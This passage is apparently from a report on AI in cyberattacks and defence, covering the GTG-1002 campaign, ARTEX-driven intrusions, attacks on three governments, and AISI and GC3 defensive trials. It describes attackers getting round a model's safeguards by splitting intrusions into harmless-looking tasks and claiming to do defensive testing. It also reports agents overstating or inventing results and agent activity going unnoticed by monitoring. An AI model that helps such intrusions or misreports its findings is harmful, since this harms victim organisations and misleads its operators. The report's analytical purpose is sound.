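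Defenders who rely on closed models can lose access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, which helps defenders as well as attackers. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

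## Use by attackers and defenders outside the laboratory

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. By December 2026, the European Commission and the British and Canadian governments had all reported attacks on their own systems in which the attackers had used, or appeared to have used, AI tools. Defenders were using frontier models to search government code and cloud systems for weaknesses.

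### What field evidence adds and lacks

Real networks have employees, forgotten machines and security teams, which Zero Energy lacked. A real intrusion can therefore show whether an AI-assisted attack succeeds against people who respond to it. It also shows which models attackers choose, which may be much weaker than the best available.

The main gap in field evidence is data on failed attacks. AISI can report that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts because it ran all ten. In the field, an attack usually becomes public only after a victim or an AI developer notices it, and nobody counts the attacks that don't become public.

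Field evidence also lacks a control group. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, many of which saw 30% to 100% more breach activity than a year earlier. The figures do not separate attacks that used AI from other attacks, and AI was not the only possible cause of the increase. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* mentions two newly discovered flaws in the programming language PHP, which affected websites around the world in October 2026.

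Investigators have to establish both who carried out an attack and what AI contributed, and neither is certain. The best evidence of AI's role is a record of the attacker's instructions to the model. Without one, investigators have to infer AI's role from the style of the code or the speed of the attack.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic had such a record for the September 2025 campaign because the attackers used its own service. It named the group GTG-1002 and published its account in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The figure of 80–90% in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from this campaign.

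The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies and told the model it was helping with defensive testing.

The table shows how the model and the people divided the work. Anthropic doesn't grade the steps, so the last column is an estimate.

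| Step | Claude's part | People's part | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets, built the framework and deceived the model | Not graded, because people did the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed hundreds of services | Gave general direction | Low |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the start of exploitation | Medium |
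| Lateral movement | Collected logins and tested what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems | Medium |
| Data collection | Searched databases, copied data and sorted it by value | Approved what to take | Low |
| Documentation | Recorded the whole attack | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams | Low |

Reconnaissance counts as low complexity here because an apprentice could do most of it with standard scanners. Writing an exploit for a particular target takes more experience, but Anthropic describes no step that clearly needed an expert. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source software.

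A complete intrusion counts as a high-complexity task, but GTG-1002 does not show that a model could finish one alone, because people decided when the attack could move from one stage to the next.

Those decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%. Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the effort across the whole campaign, including preparation.

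Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. If that means three to six, the success rate was 10–20%. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies, so some were probably well defended.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

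The account comes only from Anthropic, which names no victims and can see only what attackers do with its own models. The company also has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them. But the many failures it admits make the account more credible. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts considered the coordination and volume of the attacks new, but not the techniques.

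### A zero-day probably built with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google worked with the maker of the affected software to disclose the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

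The flaw was in a popular open-source program for administering computer systems. It let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence is the code, which contained long explanatory comments, a neat textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google doesn't believe the attackers used its own model, Gemini, but it hasn't identified which model they used.

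This evidence strongly suggests that AI wrote the exploit. It is weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google supports its conclusion by pointing to the kind of flaw. The programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the program's own login rules. Language models are better than conventional scanners at noticing such contradictions, but people can notice them too.

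Agents in live competitions still struggle with flaws of this kind, but the criminals' target was open source, so a model could have read the rules and the exception together. Google says models still have difficulty with large companies' more complicated access rules.

### Attacks with ARTEX

Most of the detailed evidence from late 2026 concerns ARTEX, a free framework that connects language models to security-testing tools. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after criminals misused it, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

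In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal data from a loan enquiry service at one bank and an employee system at another. According to the FBI, the attacks on the country's financial institutions affected about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike could establish AI's role because the attackers had left their prompts and session histories in public directories, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). The attackers mainly used a cheap DeepSeek model but also ran Claude Code and Grok.

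Attackers also used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Microsoft found that they had used it to automate scanning, password guessing and the misuse of application permissions. At the peak, they made 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Password guessing is simple, but at that speed it can still do a lot of damage.

Reports disagree about how many organisations the attackers compromised. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they gained access to more than 2,250 customer organisations, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes only attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) also describes attempts, and cites the security company Huntress, which found at least 162 compromised organisations. If these figures describe the same targets, the attackers succeeded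 against at least 7% of them.

Check Point, another security company, obtained something unusual, a record of attackers' failures. It found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had accidentally exposed their complete databases. The table combines details of three campaigns from IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026):

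| Goal | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steal cryptocurrency | 292 objectives and 400,791 agent messages in four days | 230 security findings, but no money |
| Steal certificates for signing iPhone apps | Ten services and 36 billion tokens in about two weeks | More than 300 certificates, of which three were usable |
| Steal accounts for a mobile game | 13 websites in about five days | More than 190,000 sets of login data, of which about 3.3% worked in a sample |

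The agents found real vulnerabilities and got into databases with little human help. In the certificate campaign, the operator mostly asked how the work was going and which target was closest to being compromised. But in the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents sometimes mistook a normal server reply for a successful theft. Claude had made similar false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign a year earlier.

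An attacker can profit from a method with a very low success rate if each attempt costs almost nothing. The certificate campaign cost $700 to $1,500 in model use, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate. The game campaign may have produced about 6,000 working logins even though nearly 97% of the stolen data was useless.

Ten careless operators aren't a representative sample, and better attackers may get more from the same tool. The choice of model also matters. Check Point saw safeguards interrupt an attack only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

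The NCSC has seen the same pattern in Britain, where it recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attackers exploited known weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but did not give them abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Most of these attacks therefore seem to be large-scale work of low or medium complexity, well below the level of what the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

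### Attacks on three governments

Three public institutions disclosed attacks in November 2026. The table gives only what officials have said about AI's part:

| Institution | Incident | Official position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline | Confirmed: the attackers misused a publicly available AI tool |
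| UK Department for Work and Pensions | The department detected the attack on 26 November and took some services offline | Inferred from the speed and nature of the activity |
| Government of Canada | Officials discovered a breach of the export-permit system on 25 November | The attackers appear to have used AI-enabled tools |

The Commission's statement is the firmest: its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign", according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool or the attackers. By 19 November, the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

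In Britain, the evidence for AI's involvement is less direct. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary programs can try thousands of passwords a minute. The government may have better evidence that it has not published. It has found no sign that customer data was lost, but it is still investigating.

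Canadian officials have been the most cautious about AI's role, although they have disclosed the most damage. BetaKit reports that the Canadian breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that Canada did not link its breach to the European or British attacks. The Canadian government said AI helps attackers find and use well-known vulnerabilities more quickly.

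None of the three has published which model the attackers used, which steps it carried out or how closely people directed it, so the attacks can't be graded as low, medium or high complexity. They show that governments now consider AI-assisted attacks a practical problem, but they are not evidence that a model can break into a government network by itself.

Woodward and Rogoyski, and the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU, describe incidents that became known from July 2026 onwards in which models under test also reached the systems of real organisations. The capability is therefore not limited to simulations.

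### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

Defenders can give a model things that an outside attacker rarely has, such as the source code and a safe copy of the system. AISI did this in a two-week exercise described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform, working on a copy that had the same defences but no real data.

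The exercise assumed that an attacker already had the access of an ordinary researcher. The models had to obtain greater rights, read other researchers' data or steal login secrets. AISI tried three methods:

- Code analysis: a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses.
- Autonomous probing: an agent tried to reach forbidden information in the running system.
- Guided testing: a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand.

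Code analysis produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of them were wrong or exaggerated. Some described choices the engineers had made deliberately, and others overlooked a protection elsewhere in the code. Code analysis was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time overall because only experienced engineers who knew the platform could sort the reports.

The other two methods both found an important misconfiguration that nobody at AISI had known about. It let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data in five steps. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The attack has at least medium complexity, though five steps are too few to clearly count as a long chain.

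One model found the attack for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. Neither figure includes staff time, which probably cost more. AISI says every model found something worth fixing, but it doesn't name the models or say how many reports were false, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate.

The exercise also tested the monitoring that Zero Energy lacked. A basic commercial alert system did not report any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' access rights. AISI doesn't say whether a security team could have stopped the agent in time.

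### A trial across nine public bodies

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's science and technology department, ran a larger trial. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations scanned their publicly available code. GC3 mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as reasons for the work but doesn't name the models the teams used.

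The teams could design their own methods. One team passed each finding through six AI stages, using later stages to challenge the conclusions of earlier ones. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners, then used models to investigate the results and combine separate weaknesses into possible attacks.

The trial produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical. One flaw let an outsider run code on a system that helped maintain an important government service, and could have exposed the system's access keys. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

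Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses that staff already knew about and had other protections against. GC3 doesn't say how many were new or how many reports the teams rejected as false. But the code had passed extensive checks before publication, so earlier reviewers had missed the critical flaws that were new.

GC3 concludes that the design of the process matters more than the choice of model, and that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code. This may not apply to harder work such as exploitation, where the leading models differed greatly on ExploitBench.

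### Routine work and specialist work

Both trials suggest that defenders can now routinely use models to review code and check configurations for possible weaknesses. Other organisations agree. CERT-EU reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that it has built and tested its own AI system for attacking networks to find their weaknesses.

Specialists still have to decide what the model should examine, whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is in the system being examined. AISI used a second model to filter some of the reports, but engineers checked the results. An attacker can often try an exploit and move on if it fails, whereas a defender who ignores a report has to be confident that it is false.

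Patching is not yet routine either. GC3 sees promise in AI-written patches, but people still have to set priorities, review the fixes and install them without disrupting services. Neither trial measured how well models sort alerts or respond to an ongoing attack, so neither supports calling those tasks routine.

Faster discovery can therefore leave defenders with more flaws than they can fix. During the attacks on Canada, officials warned that they might take public websites offline while they installed patches. Prime Minister Mark Carney said such interruptions were partly due to how quickly governments now had to act, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026).
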